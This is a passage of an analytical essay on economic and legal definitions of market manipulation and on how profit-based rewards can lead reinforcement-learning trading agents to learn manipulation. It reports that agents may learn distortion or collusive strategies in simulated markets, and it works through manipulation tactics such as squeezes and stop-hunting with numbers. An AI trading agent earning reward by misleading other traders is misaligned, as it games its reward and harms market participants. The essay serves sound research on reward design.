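# Profit-Based Definitions of Market Manipulation and the Training of Trading Agents

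## How traders earn money and how trading agents are trained

Market manipulation is, loosely, trading that makes money by misleading others about what an asset is worth or how many people want to buy or sell it. United States law has forbidden it since 1934 without ever defining it. Economists, with human traders in mind, have tried to define it by where a trader's profit comes from, or by how the trading affects prices and how easily others can trade. The same problem of definition now comes up in training software, because developers train trading agents by rewarding them for profit, and the amount of profit doesn't show how the agent earned it.

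Traders can earn *information profit* by knowing something about an asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. They can earn *liquidity profit* by standing ready to buy and sell, and collecting the gap between their buying and selling prices. They can also earn *distortion profit* when their own orders lead others to misjudge the asset's value or the demand for it. A single series of trades may earn all three kinds of profit.

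Some brokers now let customers' AI agents place orders for them. Jonathan Hall, a member of the UK's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech titled "Principals and Agents" on 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that such agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Two weeks later the committee wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026) that recent incidents had again shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

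### The order book and the people who use it

Most shares are traded on electronic limit order books. A *limit order* is a commitment to buy or sell up to a stated number of shares at a stated price, and it stands until the trader cancels it or someone fills it. A *market order* is an instruction to trade immediately at the best available price. The exchange's computer matches incoming market orders with waiting limit orders.

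The *bid* is the highest price at which anyone is waiting to buy, and the *ask*, or offer, is the lowest price at which anyone is waiting to sell. The *spread* is the gap between them. The *midpoint* is the price halfway between them, which economists usually take as the market's current estimate of value. With a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.10, the midpoint is $10.05 and the spread is ten cents. Someone who buys a share immediately pays five cents more than the midpoint, and someone who sells immediately gets five cents less, so trading immediately costs half the spread. A large order costs more per share because it uses up the shares on offer at the best price, and the rest of the order is filled at worse prices.

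*Liquidity* is how cheaply and in what size people can trade without moving the price. *Price accuracy* is how close the price is to the asset's underlying value, which for a share depends on the company's future cash flows. In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) treat these as a stock market's two most important characteristics and judge every kind of trading by its effect on them.

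Informed traders have information that lets them estimate a share's value more accurately than its current price does. They may have analyzed public facts carefully, read an announcement faster than everyone else, or got the information from inside the company. Uninformed traders lack such information and trade to save, to spend their savings, to change how much risk they carry, or because they like to gamble. Some people wrongly think they are informed, and economists call them noise traders.

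Market makers are professionals who keep both a bid and an ask posted, hoping to buy at the bid and sell at the ask. Today they are mostly high-frequency trading firms, which update their quotes based on order flow and other traders' quotes, without researching the company. Fox and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Jonathan Brogaard and others that found high-frequency traders supplied the liquidity for 42% of all trades.

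### Why market makers lose to informed traders

A market maker earns half the spread on average when it trades with uninformed customers, because they have no private information about whether the midpoint is too high or too low. Informed traders buy only when they think the share is worth more than the ask and sell only when they think it is worth less than the bid, so the market maker loses on average when it trades with them. It cannot turn them away because trading is largely anonymous. This problem is called *adverse selection*, and insurers face it too when they cannot tell which applicants are ill.

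Market makers can protect themselves against better-informed traders by widening the spread. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom explained the logic in a 1985 paper, which an invented example in the style of their model can illustrate. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $9 or $11, and one order in ten comes from somebody who knows which. The other nine are equally likely to be buys or sells. A buy order then raises the chance that the share is worth $11 from 50% to 55%, and its expected value from $10.00 to $10.10. To break even on average, a market maker therefore asks $10.10 and, by the same reasoning about sell orders, bids $9.90. Over ten orders, it expects to earn 90 cents on the nine uninformed ones, at ten cents each, and lose 90 cents on the informed one. If two orders in ten came from informed traders, the spread would have to double from 20 cents to 40 cents.

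Real market makers have other costs to cover, such as computers, capital and the risk of holding unsold stock. But adverse selection accounts for most of the spread in most markets, according to evidence that Fox and colleagues cite.

The market maker also changes its quotes after every trade. In the example, once a buyer has paid $10.10, the market maker thinks the share is worth $10.10, and its next quotes are $10.00 and about $10.20. Over many orders the price moves towards the share's true value, because a trader with good news keeps buying, which tips an otherwise balanced flow of orders towards purchases. Fox and colleagues liken this to an invisible hand, because market makers who only want to avoid losses end up putting the informed traders' knowledge into the price. Informed trading therefore tends to make prices more accurate and markets less liquid.

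But the market maker in the example raised its quotes without knowing who had bought, so a purchase by someone with no news would have raised them by the same amount.

### Kyle's model of information profit

Albert Kyle's 1985 paper *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* contains a model with a single round of trading, and it is the cleanest account there is of information profit. An asset currently trades at p0. Its true value v follows a normal distribution around p0 with standard deviation σv. One informed trader learns v and orders x shares (a negative x is a sale). Uninformed traders together order u shares, a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σu, unrelated to v. Market makers observe only the total, x + u, and competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of v given that total. In equilibrium:

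x = β(v − p0)

p = p0 + λ(x + u)

Here β is how many shares the informed trader buys for each dollar the asset is underpriced, and λ is the *price impact* of each share, or how much it moves the price.

To find them, start with the informed trader. Since u averages zero, the trader expects to pay p0 + λx per share, which makes the expected profit x(v − p0 − λx). That is largest at x = (v − p0)/(2λ), so β = 1/(2λ). The market makers, for their part, need the λ that best predicts v from the total order, which is βσv²/(β²σv² + σu²). Only one pair of positive values satisfies both conditions:

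β = σu/σv and λ = σv/(2σu)

For example, if σv is $2 and σu is 1,000 shares, then β is 500 shares per dollar and λ is a tenth of a cent per share. If the trader learns that the asset is worth $2 more than its price, they buy 1,000 shares, which raises the expected price by $1. That leaves an expected profit of $1 per share, or $1,000 in total. Buying more would lower the profit, because buying 1,500 shares would raise the expected price by $1.50 and leave only $0.50 per share, or $750.

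The uninformed traders pay for this. Their own orders push the price against them, up when they happen to be buying and down when they happen to be selling, and this costs them λσu², or $1,000, whatever the news. The market makers stand in between:

| News, per share | Informed trader buys | Expected price rise | Informed trader's expected profit | Uninformed traders' expected loss | Market makers' expected result |
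|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 shares | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | +$1,000 |
| $2 | 1,000 shares | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $4 | 2,000 shares | $2 | $4,000 | $1,000 | −$3,000 |

Large surprises are rare enough that, averaged over all possible news, the informed trader earns $1,000 and the market makers break even.

Moving the price only costs the trader money here. Had the price stayed at p0, the 1,000 shares would have earned $2,000 instead of $1,000. Because there is only one round, the trader has no later trade in which to exploit others' misreading of the price, so all of the $1,000 comes from the news. On average, the price ends up halfway between where it started and the true value.

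### Profit without news

Fox and colleagues give the opposite case. A trader named Mani has no special information about NetSuite, whose shares are quoted at $10.00 bid and $10.10 ask. Mani buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days. Everyone else's purchases and sales balance out, so the market makers face 1,000 surplus purchases each day. They fear that somebody has good news and raise both quotes by ten cents a day. After ten days the quotes are $11.00 and $11.10, and Mani starts to sell.

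Mani profits only if the price falls more slowly during the sales than it rose during the purchases. Suppose, for simplicity, that Mani always trades at the day's opening quotes, so the 10,000 shares cost $10.55 each on average. If sales push the price down as fast as purchases pushed it up, Mani also sells at an average of $10.55 and earns nothing. Fox and colleagues argue that traders can sometimes foresee this slower fall, contrary to an older argument by Daniel Fischel and David Ross that such manipulation cannot be profitable.

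Market makers protect themselves from Kyle's informed trader by raising their quotes after a run of purchases, because such a run usually reflects news. Mani's method relies on this caution. Any profit Mani makes is distortion profit, since there was no news behind the purchases.

### Training an agent on profit

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the software, or *agent*, receives a description of its situation. For a trading agent, this might include recent quotes, the sizes of waiting orders, its own cash and holdings, and the time left. A *policy*, usually a neural network, turns the description into probabilities for the possible actions, such as posting a bid, cancelling an ask, buying 100 shares or doing nothing. The agent acts, the market advances to the next step, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. Over many repetitions, training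 makes the actions that tended to precede high total reward more likely.

One of the simplest training methods, known as REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = α · G · ∇θ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, α is a small step size and G is the total reward that followed. The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. G decides how far to go in that direction, and if G is negative the step goes the other way.

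The obvious reward for a trading agent is the change in its wealth at each step, where wealth is its cash plus its holding valued at the midpoint. Over a whole run these changes add up to final wealth minus starting wealth, so G counted from the start of the run is the profit.

Three hypothetical agents each earn $1,000. The first trades on news, as in Kyle's example. The second is a market maker that buys 10,000 shares at $10.00 from uninformed sellers and sells 10,000 at $10.10 to uninformed buyers. The third copies Mani, buying 10,000 shares at an average of $10.55 and, because the price falls slowly, selling them at an average of $10.65. G is 1,000 for all three, so training reinforces each agent's actions with the same weight. A developer who wanted the earnings of only the first two agents would have to add something else to the reward.

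Valuing the holding at the midpoint makes the problem slightly worse. An agent that owns 10,000 shares and raises the midpoint by ten cents receives $1,000 of reward before it has sold anything. It loses this reward later if its sales push the price back down, but if the run ends first, it keeps the reward for a profit it never realized.

What an agent can learn also depends on where it trains. An untrained agent trades more or less at random, which is expensive with real money, so developers mostly use simulated markets. Some simulators replay the recorded orders of a past day. The recorded traders don't react to the agent, so it cannot learn to mislead them. Other simulators use programs that do react, including market makers that revise their quotes after each order. This is closer to a real market, but it also makes it possible for the agent to learn Mani's trade. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd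 note in *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) that agents competing in simulated markets can learn manipulative or collusive strategies.

### What United States law prohibits

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 addresses manipulation in two places. Section 9(a)(2) prohibits a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading in a security, or affects its price, if the trader does so "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale" of the security by others. Fox and colleagues point out that nearly any trading strategy meets the first half of that test, because every purchase is actual trading and many purchases move the price. Whether a strategy violates the section therefore depends on the trader's purpose.

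Section 10(b) prohibits using "any manipulative or deceptive device" in violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The Act does not define "manipulative", and the SEC's only attempt to define it in its rules refers back to Section 9. The Supreme Court has at times required a misrepresentation. When Fox and colleagues wrote, the federal appeals courts were split over whether trading alone, with no false statement, could ever be illegal manipulation. The SEC still brings such cases. Fox and colleagues counted 229 SEC enforcement actions for manipulation over five years, nearly as many as the 237 for insider trading.

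Mani tells no lies and pays for every share. Kyle's informed trader also buys and moves the price, so under Section 9(a)(2) the two differ only in purpose. With a person, a court can look for purpose in emails and testimony. A trained policy provides much less evidence of purpose, because the developer asked for profit and the network's parameters contain no statement of why it bought. A test based on the source of the money, or on the effect on the market, at least depends on things that somebody might be able to measure.

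## Choosing a definition of illegal manipulation

Some definitions of manipulation are based on the trader's intent, beliefs and source of profit. Others are based on whether the strategy damages the market's prices or liquidity. Both kinds of definition include outright fraud and exclude honest investing, but they differ on several strategies that a trading agent could plausibly learn.

### Intent, belief and the source of profit

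Daniel Fischel and David Ross proposed three conditions for manipulation in their 1991 article, *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* A trade is manipulative only if the trader intends it to move the price in a particular direction, does not believe the price would move that way without the trade, and profits solely from the ability to move the price, not from valuable information.

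Mani, who bought NetSuite shares without any news, meets all three conditions. Kyle's informed trader does not, because they expect the price to rise anyway when the news comes out, and they would earn more if their orders didn't move it. The profit condition is very close to distortion profit, but the word "solely" makes it all-or-nothing, so an agent that made $900 from news and $100 by misleading other traders would fall outside the definition.

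Fischel and Ross did not want courts to use this definition, because they thought the law should drop manipulation as an offence. *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* (Yadlin, 2001) summarises their reasons. They argued that someone who makes real rather than fictitious trades commits no fraud, whatever their intent, and that real trades barely move prices. In their view, a trader who pushes the price up by buying will push it back down by selling, and so will lose money and stop without legal intervention. They also argued that since courts cannot easily tell manipulation from investment, a ban would frighten honest investors. A federal appeals court repeated this last concern in an opinion available on FindLaw.

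Fox and colleagues think Fischel and Ross are wrong about prices and profits. Real trades do move prices, because any anonymous buyer might know something the market doesn't, and a trader can sometimes foresee that selling will lower the price less than buying raised it. Before a company announces its earnings, for example, market makers worry about insiders and react strongly to a surplus of buy orders. After the announcement they react less. A manipulator could buy before the announcement and sell after it, but the risk is considerable. Real insiders may be selling while the manipulator buys, which would leave the manipulator with a large holding when bad news arrives.

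Stop-loss orders give manipulators another opportunity. A trader who has sold borrowed shares may limit the possible loss by leaving an order to buy if the price rises above a certain level. A manipulator whose purchases push the price to that level triggers more purchases, and may trigger no such orders when selling on the way down. A "fragile" order book, with few shares on offer near the best price and no quick replacements, has a similar effect. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Adam Clark-Joseph of eight high-frequency traders in S&P 500 futures who regularly lost money on small orders and sometimes made a lot on large ones. Clark-Joseph thinks they used the small orders to test how fragile the book was.

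The clearest example of a profitable manipulation in Fox and colleagues' article involves an unusual bond that the holder can exchange for shares at the current share price. Suppose someone holds $250,000 of these bonds when the share price is $10. They borrow and sell 50,000 shares, which drives the price down to $5, and collect an average of $7.50 a share, or $375,000. At $5 a share, the bonds convert into 50,000 shares, enough to return what they borrowed. They never have to buy shares in the market, so they don't push the price back up, and they make $125,000.

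Pierre Hillion and Theo Vermaelen studied 467 such bonds, issued by 261 firms between 1994 and 1998. The firms' shares lost 34% on average over the following year. Some of those firms were probably heading for trouble anyway, so we can't attribute the whole fall to bondholders. Still, the arithmetic is enough to refute the claim that manipulation through real trades can never be profitable.

Fischel and Ross's argument that manipulators are hard to tell from investors is stronger. Fox and colleagues concede that in the earnings case the manipulator looks just like an investor whose research proved right, and they would punish only on direct evidence such as an email. But they think someone looking for stop-loss orders or a fragile order book has to test the market first, so they would penalize a profitable series of purchases and sales that followed such testing.

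A developer has a record of every order an agent placed, so evidence of testing should be easy to collect. But that evidence may be misleading, since an agent in training places many small losing orders just because it is still exploring.

### Three types and four questions

Fox and colleagues would prohibit a strategy as manipulation only if it met four conditions. It must be socially harmful and different in concept from acceptable trading. It must fit the dictionary meaning of "manipulation". It must be expected to make money often enough to matter. Finally, a practical ban must do more good than harm, counting the honest trades it would discourage.

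They find three types of strategy that qualify. Mani's strategy is *naked open market manipulation*, where the profit comes from the trades themselves. In *misstatement manipulation*, the trader lies about the company, trades at the false price and reverses the trade once the truth comes out. In *open market manipulation with an external interest*, the trader gains from the price in some other way and may be willing to lose money on the trades.

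Their example of an external interest is the case of John Mulheren. Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn owned 6,715,700 shares of Gulf & Western, and the company's chairman had told Boesky that the company would buy them back only at the market price. The shares were trading at $44.75. Boesky told Mulheren it would be great if they traded at $45. Mulheren's firm then bought 75,000 shares, and the price reached $45. Within minutes, Boesky and Icahn sold their shares to the company for about $1.68 million more than they would have received at $44.75. Mulheren lost $64,406 that day. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict, so this account is what prosecutors alleged.

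Measured by trading profit alone, Mulheren lost money. The same could happen with an agent whose owner holds other investments that depend on the price.

To decide whether a trade had an improper purpose, Fox and colleagues list the other reasons for trading, such as acting on research, providing liquidity, saving or reducing risk. If part of the trading fits none of these reasons but the trader still expected to profit from it, the profit must come from moving the price. This test identifies distortion profit by elimination and, unlike Fischel and Ross's definition, can apply to only part of someone's trading. Someone who profits from a lopsided price response by accident is not a manipulator, because they did not expect that profit when they traded.

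### Distorted prices

*The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) defines manipulation as "intentional conduct that causes market prices to diverge from their competitive level". Where competition was already imperfect, making the divergence worse also counts. Anyone who trades on private information moves the price and usually makes it more accurate, so moving a price is not enough to count as manipulation.

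Pirrong's main concern is the *squeeze*, or corner. A futures contract obliges the seller to deliver, say, soybeans at a set place in a set month, unless the seller buys the contract back first. If one trader has bought contracts for far more soybeans than there are at the delivery point, the sellers must either bring in soybeans from further and further away, at rising cost, or buy the contracts back from that trader at a high price.

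In 1989 the company Ferruzzi held contracts for five times the deliverable supply of soybeans. According to Pirrong, barges were carrying soybeans up the Illinois River to Chicago warehouses while other barges carried soybeans down it. When the July contract expired, the price in Chicago fell by about 50 cents a bushel relative to New Orleans.

A squeeze doesn't fit neatly into the three kinds of profit. Sellers caught in one know what is happening and pay because they have no cheaper alternative, so most of the profit comes from market power and none from a mistaken belief about what soybeans are worth. The trader has to build the position secretly, because sellers who saw the squeeze coming would charge more at the start. But Pirrong doesn't think this secrecy amounts to fraud, since traders hide their orders for many reasons.

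### Harm to both prices and liquidity

Kyle proposed a definition more than twenty years after publishing the model. In *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, Kyle and Viswanathan (2008) would call a strategy illegal manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that makes prices less accurate as signals for allocating resources and also makes markets less liquid for transferring risk.

This is a test of intent and effects. It doesn't mention profit, and a scheme could meet it while losing money.

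In slides for a talk with the same title, Kyle and Viswanathan (2009) criticize other definitions of manipulation. They object to defining it as deceit because the oil cartel OPEC raises prices openly. They also object to defining it as trading against one's own information, because market makers routinely do this when they keep selling to customers even though they think the price will rise.

They also do not treat "manipulation of beliefs" as wrong in itself. In Kyle's own 1985 model, the informed trader buys less than they otherwise would because market makers will draw conclusions from a large order. Every sensible trader with private information thinks about what others will infer, so making it illegal to influence those inferences would make ordinary informed trading illegal too.

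Kyle and Viswanathan call a price accurate if it is useful for deciding what to produce, store and invest in. During a squeeze, the price may correctly reflect the probability of the squeeze, so nobody can predict where it will go next, but it is still inaccurate in this sense because it attracts goods to a place that doesn't need them.

They think some schemes would be illegal under their test but very hard to prove. In a model by Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel, a trader sells borrowed shares of a sound company that needs to raise money. The falling price convinces investors that the company is bad, so they refuse to fund it and it fails. Comparing the price with the company's eventual value would therefore make the seller look well informed.

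### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each definition to six strategies. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the definition rather than stated in its source. "Bluffing" means temporarily trading against one's own information to mislead others about it, as when a trader with good news sells a little before buying a lot. In the pump-and-dump, a trader buys shares, spreads false good news about them and then sells.

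| Strategy | Fischel and Ross's conditions | Kyle and Viswanathan | Fox and colleagues | Pirrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying on one's own research | Legal* | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Routine market making | Legal* | Legal | Legal | Legal* |
| Bluffing | Legal, as information supplies part of the profit* | Legal | Unclear* | Manipulation if it distorts the price* |
| Pump-and-dump | Manipulation* | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
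| Squeeze | Manipulation* | Manipulation | Outside their three types* | Manipulation |
| Buying at the close to replace expiring contracts | Legal* | Legal | Manipulation under their timing rule* | Depends on intent and effect* |

Kyle and Viswanathan defend bluffing because it may slightly increase liquidity for other traders and because the extra profit gives people a reason to look for information. They therefore do not object to all trading that misleads others. A bluffer earns some distortion profit, so a developer who penalised all distortion profit would be stricter than Kyle and Viswanathan, but might still miss the squeeze, which they consider a clear case of manipulation.

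To see how the last row of the table works, suppose a trader holds contracts on 1,000 barrels of oil, bought at $70, that settle in cash at today's closing price. To stay exposed to the oil price, the trader buys 1,000 barrels at the close. If the close is $75, the contracts pay $5,000 and the barrels cost $75,000, a net cost of $70,000. If the purchase pushes the close up to $76, the contracts pay $6,000 and the barrels cost $76,000. The net cost is still $70,000, so the trader gains nothing by raising the price. But if the trader holds contracts on 10,000 barrels and buys only 1,000, the same $1 rise adds $10,000 to the contract payment and $1,000 to the cost of the oil, a net gain of $9,000.

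Kyle and Viswanathan have the first of these traders in mind, and compare the purchase to taking delivery of the oil. If the price jumps, they blame the people on the other side who let their contracts expire without selling any oil. Fox and colleagues would penalize anyone with an external interest who buys just before the price determines that interest's value, because they think an innocent reason for buying then would be a remarkable coincidence. But replacing an expiring contract is an innocent reason, so their rule works better for shares, which they were writing about, than for futures. An agent trading futures needs a rule that compares the size of the purchase with the size of the contracts.

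The oversized position is dangerous, though. Zhang's *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* models contract holders who buy the underlying good to raise their payoffs. Their trading makes the settlement price a noisier measure of value, which adds risk for everyone else holding the contract.

Another disagreement is over stop-loss orders. Kyle and Viswanathan list "fishing for stops" as benign because it may even out liquidity across prices, but Fox and colleagues treat it as one of the ways a manipulator makes money.

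### What counts as evidence of intent

All of these definitions depend on intent in some way, including those that focus mainly on the market. Kyle and Viswanathan admit that this is awkward. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) quotes their description of legal and illegal schemes that look identical and differ "only perhaps in private information in the mind of the perpetrator".

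American courts still give considerable weight to traders' intent. Andrew Left of Citron Research published commentary on shares that Left also traded, and argued in court that not disclosing one's trading intentions to investors isn't fraud. A federal jury in Los Angeles rejected the argument and convicted Left on 1 June 2026, according to Pryor Cashman's *Your Word Is Your Bond*. But bad intent may not be enough to prove manipulation when the trades look legitimate. Fletcher (2019), in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, objects that a theory based on intent doesn't explain how such trades hurt the market, and notes that this was a key reason a court dismissed a manipulation suit against the trading firm DRW.

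Economic evidence can sometimes show intent without a confession. In *Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982), the US commodities regulator judged a trader by the trader's intent when building up the position. Pirrong thinks this effectively makes squeezes legal, because the harm comes later, when the trader demands too many deliveries. He says regulators should look at intent at that point instead. Ferruzzi said it needed soybeans for export and processing, but it took them through its contracts at about 30 cents a bushel more than it would have paid in the ordinary market. Pirrong considers this choice strong evidence that Ferruzzi wanted to affect the price. *Losing Money to Increase Profits* (2011) bases a definition of manipulation on deliberate losses of this kind.

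A harder case is a trader who intends to move the price and honestly believes the current price is wrong. In 1926, General Motors wanted to merge with Fisher Body and planned to sell Fisher shares to lower their price. General Motors' president wrote that the sales would bring the market "more in harmony with the equities". Yadlin argues that such trading should not count as fraud if the trader's information is correct, because it moves the price closer to the true value faster than a secretive investor's trading would.

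Yadlin tested the idea on 45 Israeli stocks named in manipulation indictments. Across all 45, investors would have done well to follow the prosecutors and sell at the manipulated price. But the 22 most liquid stocks went on to earn significantly more than expected, as if the accused had been right about them. The sample is small, and a later rise in price doesn't prove that the accused knew it was coming. Yadlin's argument does at least show that wanting to move the price is different from wanting to mislead people, and a developer who penalises an agent for trying to move the price will penalise both.

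### Whether to require both kinds of harm

Kyle and Viswanathan's requirement that illegal manipulation reduce both liquidity and price accuracy protects a lot of honest trading. If reducing liquidity were enough, informed buying would be illegal because it widens spreads, even though it also makes prices more accurate. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) call this trade-off fundamental in *Informed Trading and Its Regulation*. A pension fund that sold shares to pay its pensioners could break the law whenever its sales pushed the price below the true value, if reducing price accuracy were enough, even though such uninformed trading lets market makers narrow their spreads.

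Fox and colleagues object that the requirement is too narrow. Suppose a strategy brings the price one cent closer to the true value but widens the spread by twenty cents. It does only one of the two kinds of damage, so under the requirement it can't be manipulation, even if the harm far outweighs the benefit. They see something similar when people trade on an announcement moments before everyone else has absorbed it. The price becomes accurate slightly sooner, which helps hardly anyone, and market makers widen their spreads to cover their losses.

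In law this gap may not matter much, because a strategy that isn't manipulation can still be illegal for other reasons. Kyle and Viswanathan themselves list some such strategies, including trading ahead of a customer's order. But an agent in training faces only the penalties its developer has written into the reward. If the reward penalises only strategies that do both kinds of damage, the agent can do one kind without being penalised.

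Some manipulation also does much more of one kind of damage than the other. In Fox and colleagues' version of the NetSuite story, each day of selling lowers the quotes by only five cents, so Mani sells at an average of about $10.75, makes $2,000 and leaves the quotes fifty cents higher than they started. If the company announces that it has no news, the price corrects quickly, so the harm to accuracy is trivial. The market makers have lost $2,000 to Mani, lose more during the correction, and will quote wider spreads if they expect this to happen again. Over a longer period, accuracy suffers too, because wider spreads make research less profitable. Whether Mani does both kinds of damage therefore depends partly on the period measured.

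The imbalance is reversed when the trader has an external interest. Fox and colleagues argue that market makers have no reason to widen their spreads in response to a trader like Mulheren, because the price falls back as easily as it rose and they lose nothing on average. They think the brief distortion does little harm to the wider economy, but worry that it will become more expensive to write contracts that refer to market prices. If they are right, a developer who measured only price accuracy and liquidity could miss a $1.68 million scheme almost entirely. Pirrong, however, expects manipulation through trading to reduce both liquidity and the information in prices, though Pirrong calls its overall effect on welfare very hard to judge.

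Fox and colleagues are right that the double requirement misses some harmful trading, but fixing this means deciding how many cents of spread are worth a cent of accuracy, and they don't give a figure. Without one, the double requirement is the safer basis for penalising an agent, as long as the developer deals with external interests separately and doesn't assume that all other trading is harmless.

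### Getting from harm to profit

A developer who wants to split profit using Kyle and Viswanathan's test has to add several things to it, including a choice of which hypothetical market to compare prices against. Suppose an agent with good news bluffs by selling 200 shares and then buys 1,200. Prices probably end up more accurate than if the agent had never traded, because they reflect some of the news. But they may be less accurate for a while than if the agent had simply bought 1,000 shares.

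The definition also needs a rule that relates harm to profit, because the two can differ greatly. Pirrong describes the trading firm Optiver, which in 2008 made contracts to buy or sell fuel futures at the day's settlement price, then traded heavily in the opposite direction just before and during the settlement period. The regulator put Optiver's profit at about $1 million to $2 million. But its trades moved prices across a family of oil contracts with outstanding positions worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so other people's gains and losses were far larger than its profit. There may also be no profit to split, as when Joseph Leiter tried to corner the wheat market in 1898 and lost a fortune.

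One possible rule is to remove the harmful orders and measure how much profit disappears. Suppose an agent earns $1,600 in a simulated market, and $1,000 when the developer reruns the market without those orders. Under this rule, the $600 difference would count as the profit from doing harm. It may not be distortion profit, though, because if the harmful orders were part of a squeeze, most of the $600 would come from market power.

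Finally, the developer needs a substitute for intent. One option is to test whether the agent places the same orders when other traders don't respond to them. If it stops, it was probably placing them to get that response. But a market maker might also change its orders for legitimate reasons when others don't respond, so the result is some evidence of intent but not proof.

### What a developer would have to measure

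Applying Fischel and Ross's conditions requires estimating how much the agent would have earned if its orders had not moved the price, and how it expected the price to move without those orders. Many trained policies don't produce a price forecast, so the developer would have to train a separate model to predict the price from the same information the agent had.

Under Fox and colleagues' approach, the developer would start by listing everything that makes the agent's reward depend on the price, including its owner's other investments. The way the reward is calculated may belong on the list. If a training run ends with the agent's shares valued at the midpoint, the agent has an external interest in the midpoint at that moment, much as Boesky had in the price of Gulf & Western. The developer would also have to check whether prices respond differently to the agent's purchases and sales, whether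 the agent could have foreseen this, and whether it tested the market first. If the agent can send messages, someone has to check whether they are true.

To apply Pirrong's definition, the developer needs to know what the price would have been under competition. One way to estimate this in a simulation is to rerun it with a limit on the agent's holdings, so that the agent can't corner the market. A record of the cheaper alternatives the agent passed up would help show whether it was paying to move the price.

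Kyle and Viswanathan's test requires the substitute for intent and also requires measuring price accuracy and liquidity across the whole market, with and without the agent's strategy. Price accuracy is much easier to measure in a simulation, where the developer usually chooses the asset's true value, than in a real market, where that value has to be estimated or may only become clear years later.

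## Testing whether a training market pays for moving prices

Before training starts, a developer can check whether a trader could profit in the simulated market just by moving the price. The check considers a trader who has no information, uses only market orders and makes only *round trips*, which are series of trades that begin and end with no holding. This trader can't profit from news or earn a spread by posting quotes, so if some round trip still makes money on average, the profit likely comes from the trader's own effect on the price. An agent trained in that market would then have a reason to learn the same trades.

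*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) turned this into a definition, under which a price manipulation is a round trip with positive expected profit. The definition ignores intent and deception, so meeting it shows that a market model is flawed, not that anyone broke the law. The trader in the paper has no view on where the price is going but has studied how it responds to orders. Each order has a permanent impact, which shifts all later prices, and may have a temporary impact, which changes only the price of that trade. News and other people's orders also move the price, but the trader can't foresee these moves and they average zero, so they add risk without adding expected profit.

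### Why lasting impact has to be linear

Huberman and Stanzl's main result is that only permanent price impact proportional to order size rules out a profitable round trip. The result assumes that the market responds to an order of a given size in the same way at all times and that the trader can trade often enough.

A hypothetical example shows how a trader can profit by moving the price when impact is not proportional to order size. A share starts at $10.00, an order for 100 shares moves the price permanently by one cent, and each order trades at the price after the move. Suppose impact grows with the square root of order size, so an order 16 times as large moves the price only four times as much. The trader places sixteen orders to buy 100 shares each, at $10.01, $10.02 and so on up to $10.16, for an average of $10.085. Selling all 1,600 shares in one order lowers the price by four cents,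 so they sell for $10.12 each. The profit is 3.5 cents a share, or $56.

Under linear impact, the same sale lowers the price by sixteen cents. Each share sells for $10.00, and the trader loses $136. Selling in sixteen pieces cuts the loss to $16 but can't produce a gain.

If price impact grew faster than order size, the trader would buy in large orders and sell in small ones. If purchases moved the price more than equal sales did, as they did for Mani in NetSuite, the trader could buy and sell in equal pieces. Huberman and Stanzl show that in this case the gain grows with the square of the number of trades while the costs grow more slowly, so the strategy is always profitable with enough trades.

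Temporary impact can take other shapes. When permanent impact is linear, a trader can't expect to profit from moving prices if purchases and sales of the same size have equal and opposite effects and the price move the trader pays immediately is at least half the lasting one.

A linear rule can still allow profitable round trips if it changes over time. In one of their examples, each share traded moves the price by $1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. Starting from $10, a trader buys one share at $11 and another at $12, then sells both at $12 and makes $1. Buying two shares each time makes $4. Their general condition implies that no round trip would be profitable if impact in the third period were at least 25 cents a share. A developer whose simulated market is much deeper at some hours than at others therefore has to check for profitable round trips across the whole day,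 even if the rule is linear at every moment.

Huberman and Stanzl prove that uninformed traders can't make money in Kyle's model by pretending to be informed, contrary to what the economist Fischer Black suspected. A simulator that uses Kyle's price rule therefore passes the test.

### A market that fails

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, deliberately built a market that fails the test and trained an agent in it. Trading lasts T = 21 steps. If the agent buys v_t at step t (a negative v_t is a sale), then:

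S_t = S_{t−1} + f(v_t) + noise

price paid = S_{t−1} + κv_t

The function f is the permanent impact, and κ = 0.0003 sets the temporary impact. A trade doesn't pay for its own permanent impact, but every later trade does. The expected cash from a round trip is therefore

−Σ f(v_t)(v_{t+1} + … + v_T) − κΣv_t²

Suppose first that f is linear, f(v) = θv, with θ = 0.0001. The trades add up to zero, so the square of their total is zero too. That square equals the sum of the squares plus twice the sum of all the products of different trades, which means the products add up to −½Σv². Expected cash is then

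(θ/2 − κ)Σv² = −0.00025 Σv²

This is negative for every round trip. It would become positive if κ fell below θ/2, which has the same factor of one half as Huberman and Stanzl's condition.

Tsaknaki and colleagues instead use concave impact, f(v) = θ|v|^0.1 for purchases and the same with a minus sign for sales. Size now hardly matters: an order 20 times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as much. Suppose the agent buys an amount a at each of the first n steps and sells everything in equal pieces over the rest. Their formula for the expected cash is

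A·a^1.1 − B·a²

A = (nθ/2)[(n + 1) − (T − n − 1)(n/(T − n))^0.1]

B = κ[n + n²/(T − n)]

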